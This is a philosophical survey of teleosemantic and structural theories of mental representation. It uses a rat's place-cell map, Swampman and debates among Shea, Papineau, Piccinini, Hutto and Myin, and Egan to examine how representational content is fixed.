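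Shea could reply that his notion of success is less demanding than Rupert suggests. He regards functions and contents as descriptive, so succeeding is just producing an outcome that one of the three processes has stabilised. When a rat reaches the same place from many directions, its behaviour also clearly departs from the null hypothesis. The two descriptions of what needs explaining therefore overlap. Rupert also grants that causal explanations of stabilisation might ground content roughly as Shea proposes.

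The statistical approach also has trouble with error. Shea (2013) points out in *Naturalising Representational Content* that a state is often more tightly correlated with something close to the senses than with the distant thing it seems to represent. The state that correlates with Pat's presence may correlate even more tightly with a certain pattern of light on the retina. If a stranger who looks like Pat produces the same pattern, the pattern will predict the greeting better than Pat's presence does. If the state represented the best predictor, greeting the stranger would involve no misrepresentation. Rupert does not say that a state always represents the best predictor, but he would need some other reason to choose Pat. On Shea's theory, the reason is that recognising Pat, rather than the pattern of light, directly explains why the habit of greeting became stabilised.

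The case of "stamp" and "lamp" is less of a threat than it looks, because a state could get its content from ordinary reading and keep it when it has an odd effect in an experiment. Rupert anticipates this reply. He argues that Shea counts two states as the same representation only if the system processes them in the same way, and that it may not do so in the ordinary and odd cases. But Shea allows some variation in processing. He describes a register in the brain that represents how many things a person has seen or heard, whether she then reports the number by pressing a button or moving a slider.

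Delusions and outbursts of frustration are more difficult cases for Shea's theory. Shea can say that they involve beliefs and conscious states, which his theory does not cover. Rupert replies that cognitive scientists put such states into the same models as unconscious ones and do not treat them as a separate level. If he is right, the limits of Shea's theory do not match a boundary in the science it is meant to explain, and some states in those models will need another source of content.

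## Whether the functions that fix content need a history

Millikan, Neander and Shea disagree about which functions matter to content, but all three define functions by past events. When Shea says that reaching food is a rat's task, he means partly that reaching food has helped to shape or preserve the rat's behaviour. Yet a brain with the same present organisation would work in the same way whatever its past, so present organisation may seem enough to determine its functions.

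### Swampman

The best-known argument for this comes from a story that the philosopher Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by a freak accident, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks just as Davidson would. Philosophers have turned the story into an argument against teleosemantics:

1. At the moment he appears, Swampman has no history of selection or learning.
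2. He nonetheless has representations, for instance of the water he is standing in and the dry bank nearby.
3. According to teleosemantics, nothing has representations without a history of selection or learning.

The last premise only states what the theory implies, so anyone who accepts the other two has to reject teleosemantics.

We may find it hard to deny that Swampman represents things because we imagine him as conscious, so a rat is a better test case. Suppose lightning creates a duplicate of our trained rat at the start of its training maze. The duplicate's place cells are linked in the same way as the original's, so it runs through junction A to the food.

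If the duplicate's map has content, Millikan's theory is wrong about both status and content. A hybrid account can still be right about status, because the duplicate's cells meet the four conditions for structural representation without any history. They match the maze, guide the duplicate's running, run through routes while it rests and can change when the maze changes. But if the account uses teleosemantics for content, it implies that the duplicate has a map that is not a map of anywhere. It could avoid this by using Fodor's theory, on which content depends on how the cells would respond in various circumstances, not on their past.

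On Cummins's view, the duplicate's map has the same content as the original's, because content is intrinsic to the map's structure. But he thinks targets depend on functions. If functions need a history, the duplicate's map has no target, so the duplicate cannot be in error when it uses the map. A task-oriented account that relies on proper function has a similar problem, because the duplicate has no task that its map could help it succeed at.

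### Papineau's reply

David Papineau defends teleosemantics but concedes that past selection may add little to our understanding of how representations work today. If we know what a frog's signal is about, we can tell when snapping will get the frog an insect without knowing how frogs evolved. His claim is about what representation is, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. People once recognised water by its look and taste, but a liquid with the same look and taste and a different chemistry would not be water. Similarly, Swampman may seem to represent things but lack the underlying property that real representers share.

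Peter Schulte objects that the comparison with water fails. Being made of H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but an animal's present dispositions depend on the current state of its brain, and Swampman's brain is the same as Davidson's. Even if representation and selection always go together in the actual world, that isn't enough to show that selection is what makes something a representation, just as covering 71% of the earth isn't what makes a liquid water.

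Papineau answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features recur together across its members, but need not explain how each member comes to have them. Copies of *Moby Dick* all contain the same words because they come from one original, whatever their paper and ink are made of. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies share keen senses, an ability to swoop and large mouths or beaks because natural selection equipped each to catch insects in the air.

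Papineau thinks representational systems are like these insect-eaters. They match internal states to conditions in the world and use these states to guide behaviour. They usually also recognise the same thing from different angles, represent simple features such as edges on the way to representing shapes, and adjust through conditioning. Representational systems have evolved separately many times, and similar selective pressures explain why these features go together. Papineau concludes that being shaped by such pressures is what makes something a representational system, so Swampman does not have one.

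This is a reasonable answer to Schulte, but it supports a historical account of status better than one of content. The pressures that gave both frogs and monkeys representational systems do not explain why a particular cell in a rat represents the north-east corner. One could accept Papineau's argument and still hold a hybrid account, in which history determines status and present relations determine what each state is about.

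Papineau's reply also depends on swamp creatures being imaginary. He accepts that if there were many real ones, selection would not be the property that all representers share. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, therefore offers a similar argument that relies only on real organisms. *Functions and mental representation* describes how genetic engineers might produce humanlike individuals who were not products of natural selection in the required sense, and concludes that representation should not depend on natural selection. Such individuals would be harder to dismiss than Swampman, but a teleosemanticist could look for other sources of function, such as the engineers' intentions or the individuals' own learning.

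### How soon a duplicate could have content

On Shea's theory, the duplicate rat has no task functions when it first appears, because nothing has yet stabilised its behaviour. Reaching food becomes one of its tasks once the rat has eaten and learned to return. Reaching food can also become a task because eating helps keep the rat alive. Shea calls this a "very modern history" theory of functions, and it allows the duplicate's map to have content within a day.

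Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, also argues that Swampman's states come to have content. He still requires content to depend on structures that persist for a reason that gives them a function. The duplicate's links would meet this requirement once they persisted because they had led to food.

A problem with this view is that we can explain the duplicate's second trip by what its map represents, but not its first, although its brain has hardly changed in between. Shea could reply that the first trip succeeds only by coincidence, so there is no achievement to explain. By the second trip, the rat is heading for the food because it got food there the first time.

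Richmond, in *What really lives in the swamp*, uses the early moments against teleosemantics in a different way. Richmond agrees with Millikan that we cannot learn what representation is by treating Swampman as an example of it, because he resembles us only by accident. But we can use him as researchers use cardboard cutouts of flies and worms. Although the cutouts aren't prey, researchers learn which features of real prey a toad relies on by testing which cutouts it will attack. Similarly, we can take away Davidson's history and ask whether scientists' explanations of him relied on it.

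Suppose we send Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and the scientists study memory, navigation and perception with brain recordings and computer models, without knowing which subject they have. Richmond sees no reason to think that the laboratory with Swampman would do any worse, and concludes that representational explanations do not rely on selection history. Teleosemanticists agree that we should define a scientific kind by its role in explanations, so by their own standard they should not define representation by its history. If they reply that Swampman has acquired a little history by the time he is studied, we can study him sooner.

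The rat example makes it easier to see what this argument leaves out. Both laboratories could explain how the links among the cells lead a rat to the food. But if the scientists added that the links match the maze because the rat had explored it, they would be right about the trained rat and wrong about the duplicate. Richmond sets aside questions about how a capacity arose, whereas Dretske and Shea expect content to explain, in part, how behaviour came to be as it is. The experiment counts against them only if cognitive scientists do not use content for that purpose, and a psychologist who says that a rat has learned where the food is seems to be using it that way.

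### Piccinini's functions without selection

Another response is to keep functions but define them without natural selection. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, starts from four things organisms must at least sometimes achieve, namely survival, development, reproduction and helping others. He calls them goals in a minimal sense, in that they take work and a population whose members all failed at them would eventually die out. A trait's function is its stable contribution to such goals. Pumping is a heart's function because it helps keep the animal alive, regardless of what earlier hearts did.

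The function of a nervous system is to control the organism's behaviour. According to Piccinini, it does this with a *simulation*, a system of internal states that is homomorphic to its target and can change roughly as the target changes. The nervous system has three functions that involve the simulation:

- It builds and maintains a simulation of the body and its surroundings.
- It uses the simulation to issue motor commands.
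- It updates the simulation using signals from the body and surroundings, together with its own motor commands.

Piccinini defines a structural representation as a system with the function of having four features: structural correspondence, action guidance, decouplability, and activation by signals from the target. He accepts a version of informational teleosemantics, on which a state's content is the information it has the function of carrying.

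A system that performs the three functions has all four features. It also uses signals from its surroundings to update its states, so those states carry information about the surroundings. The same facts therefore make the states representations and give them content, which is why Piccinini calls vehicles and content "two sides of the same coin".

### What this means for the hybrid account

If Piccinini is right, Ramsey's division of labour is unnecessary. A hybrid theorist first establishes that four place cells linked in a ring work as a map, then uses a second theory to choose among the eight ways of pairing them with the corners of a box. On Piccinini's account, we cannot establish that the cells work as a map without looking at the signals that activate them, and only one of the eight pairings agrees with those signals.

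The difference comes from Piccinini's definition. Gładziejewski requires that the system can detect representational error, while Piccinini requires that the target activates the representation, which does much of what a causal theory of content would do. A hybrid theorist could fairly object that Piccinini has put a theory of content inside his theory of status, and that we can still distinguish the two. But Piccinini's account of learning gives a further reason to keep them together.

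He asks how a brain comes to process its states in ways that suit their contents. In an ordinary computer, a programmer who knows what the symbols mean makes sure the program infers "there is a barking animal" from "there is a dog", and not "there is a meowing animal". A brain has no programmer, so if it acquired contents first and then had to find suitable operations, some mechanism would need access to the contents apart from the vehicles that carry them, which does not seem possible.

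Piccinini answers that a single learning process builds the representations and the operations together. Suppose a rat turns towards the food at junction A and meets a new wall. The failed prediction weakens the link between the cells for A and those for the food. This changes both which places the map shows as joined and which route the rat will take next. Piccinini calls this *active learning*. It requires signals from the body and surroundings, as well as internal signals of how well the animal is doing, such as reward and punishment.

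Feedback is also supposed to explain why a cell represents a corner and not the light it reflects into the rat's eye. When the rat turns its head, the pattern on its retina changes but the corner stays put. To predict what the rat will meet as it moves, its brain has to extract what stays constant about the corner and disregard what changes only because the rat has moved.

Piccinini explains misrepresentation in a similar way. Suppose someone sees a horse on a dark night and her brain activates its representation of a cow. Using this representation, her brain predicts that the animal will moo and will look more like a cow up close. The representation misrepresents the animal because another available to her, that of a horse, would lead to better predictions. A properly functioning brain will switch to the better representation once it has enough feedback.

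This definition has trouble with forced errors, as when a rat's map cannot show that a door is one-way. No representation available to the rat would do better than the map it uses, so on Piccinini's definition the map does not misrepresent the door. He could still call the map inaccurate, because he thinks neural representations track their targets with varying accuracy. But he would then need a standard of accuracy other than the best prediction the rat could have made.

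It is also not entirely clear whether the duplicate rat's cells have content on Piccinini's account. He denies that evolution gives states their representational functions, and that content becomes fixed at the end of a learning period, because brains never stop learning. But he holds that neural representations cannot exist without interaction with the body and surroundings over time, which the duplicate has not had. He distinguishes the learning that creates content from the tracking that defines it. If the power to track is enough for content, the duplicate's cells have content immediately. If learning is essential, they need a short history of learning to have content, even though their functions need no history of selection.

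### Lee's mechanistic approach

In *Mind, meaning and mechanism*, Lee (2019) treats explanations that mention representations as a kind of mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a capacity by showing how organised parts produce it. Lee uses a mechanistic interpretation of cognitive science to indicate what sort of thing a representation might be, and the structural account to provide the criteria for a representational mechanism. A "mechanistic account of content" is then supposed to explain how such a mechanism can have semantic properties without a person to interpret it.

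Like a hybrid account, the approach has a separate part for content, but that part belongs to the same explanatory framework as the rest. The first task-oriented definition in Lee and Calder shows how this could work without appeal to history. The explanation starts with the duplicate rat's capacity to reach food, which depends on links among its place cells. The content of those links is how the maze must be for the rat to reach the food. This explanation does not depend on how the links came about.

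Choosing the relevant capacity is difficult because the duplicate can also leave footprints, and we could describe a mechanism for that too. If scientists' interests decide which capacity matters, the rat's map has no definite content until somebody studies it, which was Morgan's objection to Ramsey. Piccinini's goals would give a better reason to choose the capacity to reach food, because reaching food helps keep the rat alive and leaving footprints does not. A mechanistic account could therefore work without selection history, but it would probably still need some theory of function.

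### Malfunction

Historical theories can easily account for a thing failing to do what it is for, because a diseased heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one. Dretske imagines a whirlwind that assembles an exact copy of his car, and he expects us to agree that the copy's fuel gauge lacks the function of indicating fuel. If so, its needle could stick without anything malfunctioning.

Piccinini says that a diseased heart has the function of pumping because some other things of its type can pump. This works when one animal is sick, but suppose an epidemic damages the navigation system of every living rat. If only living rats count, these systems no longer have the function of mapping, so none is malfunctioning. If past rats count too, the function depends partly on history. Piccinini also has to say what makes a damaged organ a heart. Biologists would usually appeal to descent, but he would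 have to appeal to some present similarity.

*The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* raises a related problem for theories that base content on an organism's present dispositions. If the dispositions depend on the organism's actual body and environment, representations lose their content in unfavourable conditions. A rat with an injured leg might no longer be disposed to reach the food, but its map should still have content. The theory could appeal instead to what the rat would do in suitable conditions, but then something has to determine which conditions are suitable. The paper argues that design and selection determine this, which makes the theory historical after all. One could try to define suitable conditions as those that are common now, but the epidemic example is a problem for that definition too.

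Historical theories therefore do better on malfunction. This advantage matters less for misrepresentation, because many errors occur without any malfunction. For example, a rat with a healthy brain may run into a wall in a new maze.

### Determinacy

Neither approach makes content fully determinate, and they leave different questions open. A theory that appeals to training can distinguish the map of a box in Oslo from the map of an identical box in Lima. Piccinini thinks we should not try to draw such distinctions. If an animal cannot tell two substances apart, he says, its state represents both. He compares this to the word "jade", which people used for two different minerals long before chemists discovered the difference. By the same reasoning, both rats have maps of any box like the ones they know. This explains why the rats could be swapped without changing their behaviour, but we cannot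 then say that a rat in the wrong box is using a map of somewhere else.

Piccinini, too, thinks the choice of label can be harmless in the frog's case. He holds that neuroscientists determine what a neuron represents by finding what it responds to most under relatively good conditions. If "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" pick out the same things where frogs live, he thinks we can use any of them. But if some of the small dark things around a pond are bits of debris, the labels pick out different things even in the frog's ordinary surroundings. We then have to choose whether the signal represents what it responds to or what benefits the frog, which is where Neander and Millikan disagreed.

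The approaches can also disagree when an animal's circumstances change. Suppose a rat learned to choose the corner with the most food, which was also the warmest. Its keepers now feed it by hand in a cold room, and going to the warm corner only keeps it from freezing. If the original training fixes content, the neurons guiding the rat's choice are still about food, so they misrepresent the warm, empty corner. If only their current contribution to survival matters, they are about warmth and are accurate. Shea's theory could eventually give the second answer too, since he counts recent learning and persistence. Piccinini requires a contribution to be stable, but it is hard to say how many cold days would make it so.

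### Explaining success

A non-historical theory can explain why a rat reaches food today by pointing to how its map matches the maze and guides its movements. The explanation is the same for the trained rat and its duplicate. A historical theory cannot use content to explain the duplicate's first success. This is a disadvantage if we think the match explains both rats' success in the same way.

But we may also want to know why the rat's map matches the maze. The maze has five places, so there are 1,024 possible layouts. If lightning assembled a rat's links at random, with every layout equally likely, the chance of an exact match would be about 0.1%. The trained rat's links match because it explored the maze, whereas the duplicate's match by luck.

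Historical theories include this difference in what content explains. A non-historical theorist can accept the same facts about training but treat them as the cause of the map's accuracy, not as part of what gives the map its content. This division seems reasonable, but it requires her to say what the match itself contributes. If she says only that the rat survived because its map performed its function, and that the function is to help the rat survive, she has explained very little. She has to add that the rat found food because the map's links matched the corridors it ran through, and that the rat would have failed if a corridor on its route had been missing.

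## Whether function and resemblance together amount to content

We can explain how a rat finds food by saying that the links among its place cells match the corridors it runs through, and that learning preserved those links because they matched. This explanation makes no reference to truth or accuracy, and some philosophers think the rat's map has a structure and a function but no content.

### The hard problem of content

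Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin call the difficulty of explaining content in naturalistic terms the *hard problem of content*. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain 2021) presents it as a contrast between a poorer and a richer relation a mind can have to the world.

They illustrate the poorer relation with a car in which a signal tracks the light outside and switches on the headlights when it gets dark. If the signal fails, the driver cannot see the road. Hutto and Myin accept that many states in animals work like this. Something in the surroundings reliably causes the state, the state reliably causes a response, and natural selection favoured it for doing both. But they deny that this gives the state the function of saying that "things stand thus and so", a phrase they take from Charles Travis. Its function may only be to guide the animal's responses to things of a certain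 kind.

Mann and Pain find two criteria for the richer relation in Hutto and Myin's books:

- *Truth-evaluability*: the state can be true or false.
- *Intensionality*: the state represents its object in a particular way, so two states can represent the same object differently.

A case like Fred's shows most clearly why the intensionality criterion is needed. Fred reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died, and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved neighbour, has died, and Fred is upset. He does not know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. His two beliefs are true in the same circumstances, but only the second explains why he is upset.

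Hutto and Myin think that teleosemantics fails on both criteria. They conclude that we must either give up naturalism or accept that the most basic kinds of mind have no content, and they choose the latter. On their view, people have thoughts with content only because they take part in social practices such as making claims. A frog has only what Hutto and Myin call *Ur-intentionality*, a way of being directed at things without representing them. Proper functions still set a standard for it. When a frog snaps at a pellet, the snap fails to do what such snaps are for, but the frog has not represented anything falsely.

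### The argument against structural accounts

In a 2019 paper, Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Hutto apply this criticism to structural representation. Lee and Calder quote their reconstruction of the reasoning they reject, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A vehicle R is structurally similar to some state of affairs T.
2. R can mirror T more or less accurately, so R has accuracy conditions.
3. Anything with accuracy conditions has content.
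4. So R represents T.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto object that we can use a similarity between two things to make true or false claims, but it does not follow that either thing is about the other. Suppose a builder puts up two houses to the same plan. A plumber who knows one house can use it to predict where the pipes run in the other. If the builder departed from the plan, the plumber will be wrong about the second house, but the first house will not have misrepresented it.

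They accept that structural similarity can help cause successful behaviour. They also regard massive indeterminacy, the problem that a structure matches countless things, as a distraction. Even if we could single out one match, we would still have to explain why a match amounts to a claim.

They are right that similarity by itself is not sufficient for content. Their argument most damages Cummins's view that a map has its content because of its structure alone. Lee and Calder also deny that similarity is sufficient, and appeal instead to the map's part in a task. On their view, we call the map accurate or inaccurate because the rat's success depends on how well the map matches the maze.

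The plumber example shows what this reply adds and where it is weak. When he relies on the first house to decide where to drill in the other, the first house is standing in for the other, and his success depends on how well they match. We can still attribute the whole mistake to his beliefs. Nothing in the rat's brain holds beliefs about the map, so if the rat runs into a wall, only the map itself could have been inaccurate. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto can say that nothing was inaccurate, and that the rat simply relied on links that did not match the maze and hit the wall.

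Lee and Calder see no reason to think that content requires an agent, but if someone insists that it does, they are willing to replace the word with *schmontent*. A mechanism that meets the four conditions for structural representation is *schmaccurate* when it corresponds to something well enough to cause success, other things being equal, and *schminaccurate* when it does not. They think this would preserve more or less everything about structural representations that matters to science, so the disagreement would be mostly verbal.

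This definition ties schmaccuracy too closely to success, just as the first task-oriented definition of content tied accuracy too closely to it. Under it, a map that wrongly shows a corridor is still schmaccurate if the rat never needs that corridor. It would be better to define schmaccuracy by the match itself and ask separately how much of a match the rat needed.

With this change, Lee and Calder's suggestion seems right for rats, since both sides can give the same explanation of the rat's behaviour. But the choice of word could matter for a theory of people. If a rat's map has content, a human belief might be a more elaborate case of the same thing. If the map has only schmontent and beliefs have something else, we still have to explain the difference. Hutto and Myin attribute it to social practices.

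### Mann and Pain's defence of teleosemantics

According to Mann and Pain, Hutto and Myin assume that teleosemanticists try to make content by adding function to correlation. Smoke correlates with fire but is not true or false, and it is hard to see how giving smoke a function would change that. Mann and Pain accept that this may fairly describe Dretske's and Neander's theories, but they think Millikan's is different.

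Mann and Pain distinguish *cues* from *signals*. Smoke is a cue because animals can use it to avoid fires, but nothing produces it for them to use. A bee's dance is a signal because the dancers and the bees that follow them have evolved to fit one another. The functions of the dancers and followers determine which location each dance is supposed to correspond to, and Mann and Pain call this a *mapping relation*. A signal is true if the state of affairs it is supposed to correspond to obtains, and false otherwise. A cue cannot be false, because it is not supposed to correspond to anything.

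A signal can also be true by accident. Suppose a frog's visual system misfires just as an insect comes within reach. The signal is true and the frog gets fed. This case favours Millikan's account, which distinguishes whether a signal is true from whether the mechanism that produced it was working properly, as we do when somebody guesses correctly.

However, being supposed to correspond to something is not enough for content. A chameleon's skin is supposed to match the branch it sits on, but if the skin is green and the branch is brown, we would not call the skin false. Millikan can explain this, because no receiver uses the colour of the skin to adjust its behaviour to the branch, whereas bees use the dance to fly to where the nectar should be. So the defence depends on the receiver as well as on the function of corresponding.

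Mann and Pain also discuss an objection from John Haugeland. He imagines a species of bird that has come to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies around them are yellow. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also sets off the birds' yellow-detector, though butterflies with this pattern are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argues that we cannot say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because this is how the detector normally works in healthy birds. He accepts that a single bird can be abnormal for its species, but not that the whole species can be wrong. He thinks genuine truth and falsity require a creature to be committed to objects being consistent, so that it could check a butterfly's colour in some other way.

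Mann and Pain answer that this commitment might depend on proper functions, including those that come from learning or culture. Millikan's theory also allows a more direct reply. Avoiding yellow things helped earlier birds only when it kept them from eating poison, so the signal is about poison. Even a healthy bird that rejects a harmless striped butterfly therefore misrepresents it. The whole species can be wrong about these butterflies, though not about every butterfly its ancestors met. Haugeland's objection works better against theories that base content on what normally sets off the detector.

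Mann and Pain deny that teleosemantics has to provide intensionality. Following Richard Kimberly Heck, they suggest that Fred's beliefs have the same content but different vehicles. Millikan's theory of concepts is similar. She posits *unicepts*, mental structures whose function is roughly to stand in for a particular thing whenever we meet it or hear about it. Fred has two unicepts for one man. The name "Clemens" activates the one he uses in his beliefs about his neighbour, and "Twain" activates the other. We can therefore explain, without positing a second kind of content, why only the grocer's news upset him.

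This deals with the Fred example, but Hutto and Myin also rely on Jerry Fodor's point that selection cannot separate contents that always occur together. The frog has only one signal, so we cannot answer Fodor by finding a second vehicle. We have to appeal to something like Millikan's account of what the tongue's control system needs, or Shea's account of which correlation directly explains the frog's success. Mann and Pain can reasonably reject the demand for different ways of representing one man, but they still need to answer the old question of whether the frog's signal represents flies or food.

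Mann and Pain worry that without the intensionality criterion, Millikan's dispute with Hutto and Myin would be purely verbal. Both sides accept that the frog's visual system signals to its tongue, that the two evolved together, and that proper functions determine when something has gone wrong. Millikan calls the signal false when there is no insect, but Hutto and Myin do not.

Combining function with structure strengthens the case for content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto complained that similarity does not make one thing about another. But if the rat's navigation system has the function of producing links that match the rat's surroundings, the links are supposed to match the maze, whereas a house is not supposed to match its neighbour. Structure also lets us locate errors, which the frog's signal does not. If the maze has only five of the six corridors on the map, we can identify the wrong link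 and correct the map by changing that link alone. Such a map comes much closer to describing the maze as being a certain way than a signal that triggers a snap comes to describing anything. A critic could still hold that only people who make claims can describe anything, but would need a separate argument for that.

### Egan's deflationary account

Frances Egan thinks that scientists can keep talking about content without solving the hard problem. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she asks how internal representations get their meanings and what it is for an internal state to function as a representational vehicle. These look like the content-determination question and the status question, but her answers differ from a hybrid theorist's.

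Her example is a machine that adds. A *realisation function* specifies how the machine's physical states make up the vehicles, such as numerals, that matter to how it works. An *interpretation function* assigns a number to each vehicle. The machine adds if going into the states for any two numbers, such as 2 and 3, causes it to go into the state for their sum, 5. In the rat, the realisation function would pick out the firing patterns and the links that affect the rat's route, and the interpretation function would pair them with places and corridors.

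For Egan, a state functions as a representation if and only if a theory picks it out as a vehicle and an interpretation assigns it a content. We therefore cannot follow Ramsey's recommendation to settle whether a state functions as a representation first and look for its content later. Whether it functions as one depends partly on theorists, since they do the interpreting, but its causal role does not, and in this sense she is a realist about vehicles. She asks only what it is to function as a representation in an explanation of a cognitive capacity, so she thinks we learn little from cases like Ramsey's toy car.

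Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, shows how much a theory can explain without saying that internal states represent things like hands or corridors. On one theory of reaching, the brain works out how to move the hand by subtracting the hand's position from the target's, treating each as a vector. A sailor who knows the distance and bearing from his home port to both his ship and some buried treasure can use the same subtraction to plot a course to the treasure. Egan calls the vectors the *mathematical content* of the states involved, and the hand and target their *cognitive content*. Egan places the mathematical content in the theory proper, along with facts about which internal states normally go with which conditions in the environment, and treats the cognitive content as part of an informal gloss.

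The environment limits which glosses scientists can reasonably use. We could not interpret a brain state as representing share prices unless it tracked the market. But a frog's signal correlates with flies, with food, and with small, dark, moving things, and Egan thinks the choice among these depends on what we want to explain. *Fly* may suit an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, while *small, dark, moving thing* may suit an explanation of how its visual system works.

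Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises the book she published in 2025. She claims that treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had another content or none, and that we always have some practical purpose in attributing content. On her view, states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, which lets us sort the workings of a mechanism into accurate runs and mistakes. This is useful because we usually describe the capacities we want to explain, such as knowing where an object is, in terms of representation.

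When the rat runs into the wall, the theory proper can include the links, the route they produced and the missing corridor. Calling the map inaccurate is a gloss on this explanation. Egan takes the same view of research on place cells. William Bechtel argues that neuroscientists were trying to find out what the cells represent. She answers that they discovered what makes the cells fire and how this firing affects behaviour, and that saying the cells represent places adds nothing theoretically significant.

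Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that our inability to specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. This is a good objection, because the facts about the toad exclude nearly every possible content, and a realist could say that its neurons have a content less precise than any of our words. Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had a different content. The eye and the ear might perform the same computation, but whether their states are of the same kind may depend on what they represent. Similarly, a barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures.

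Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that scientists cannot identify vehicles without assigning content. Experimenters look for neural signals that vary with what they take the signals to represent, such as a feature of a stimulus. As they revise their view of what is represented, they may also change their view of the vehicle, moving from how fast a cell fires to when it fires, or from one cell to a population. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that a theorist looking for vehicles needs an experimental variable of this kind. But an experimenter can look for cells whose firing varies with a rat's position without assuming that the cells represent it. Even if she does assume this, the assumption could guide her research without being part of the finished theory.

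It is harder to say which correlations the finished theory should include. A reader of the summary raised this question, and Egan replied that "Explanatory relevance is, in part, a pragmatic notion." If so, our interests affect the theory proper as well as the gloss, because they help determine which facts about the environment it includes. The reader concluded that Egan's distinction between theory and gloss is untenable. Egan answered that describing what we want to explain in representational terms does not make the explanation representational. That is true, but our interests still affect what goes into the theory.

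This is also where she differs most from Shea. In his replies to reviewers, Shea reports her charges that his theory has an unrecognised pragmatic element and gives content no explanatory role. He assumes there are objective facts about what explains a rat's success. If he is right, the correlations and correspondences that directly explain it can fix the content of the rat's map regardless of our interests. But if explanatory relevance depends on our purposes, then on his theory content does too.

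### What the critics could accept

Egan's position may be closer to Hutto and Myin's than it looks. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if deflationists are right, we have reason to think some forms of cognition have no content. Egan could agree that nothing in the rat has content apart from a gloss, but she thinks the gloss is too useful to give up.

Hutto and Myin could accept most of the facts a hybrid account relies on, including that the links match the maze and that learning preserved them because they match it. They would reject both conclusions a hybrid theorist draws. In their view, the structural conditions show only that the rat exploits a similarity, and teleosemantics shows only what the rat is directed at. Egan could also accept the structure and the history, but she denies that history determines content for every purpose. A scientist who wants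 to know how a rat finds its way today may do better to interpret its cells by what they respond to now.

Task-oriented accounts use two ideas, target and content, and Hutto and Myin could accept something like the first. They write that basic minds "target, but do not contentfully represent" things. They can therefore say that a rat in a new maze is dealing with that maze, using links that suited the old one, but they would deny that the links specify a layout that the new maze lacks. Egan's method is closer to the task-oriented approach, since she also begins with the capacity we want to explain. But she would treat both the target and the content as parts of a gloss, and would not expect the rat's task to give its map the same content for every investigator.

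Hutto and Myin have less to object to in a combined account, where proper function fixes both the task and the target, because they already use proper functions to explain what an animal is directed at. They would still deny that structure and task together give the map content. Egan would object to more of it, because it replaces the theorist's choice of task with a biological fact. She could point out that the rat's navigation system has a series of functions, from mapping the surroundings to keeping the rat alive, and that we picked mapping because it gave the explanation we wanted. Millikan would reply that we should choose the most general description that explains how the system works. This answers Egan only if our interests do not decide which description that is.
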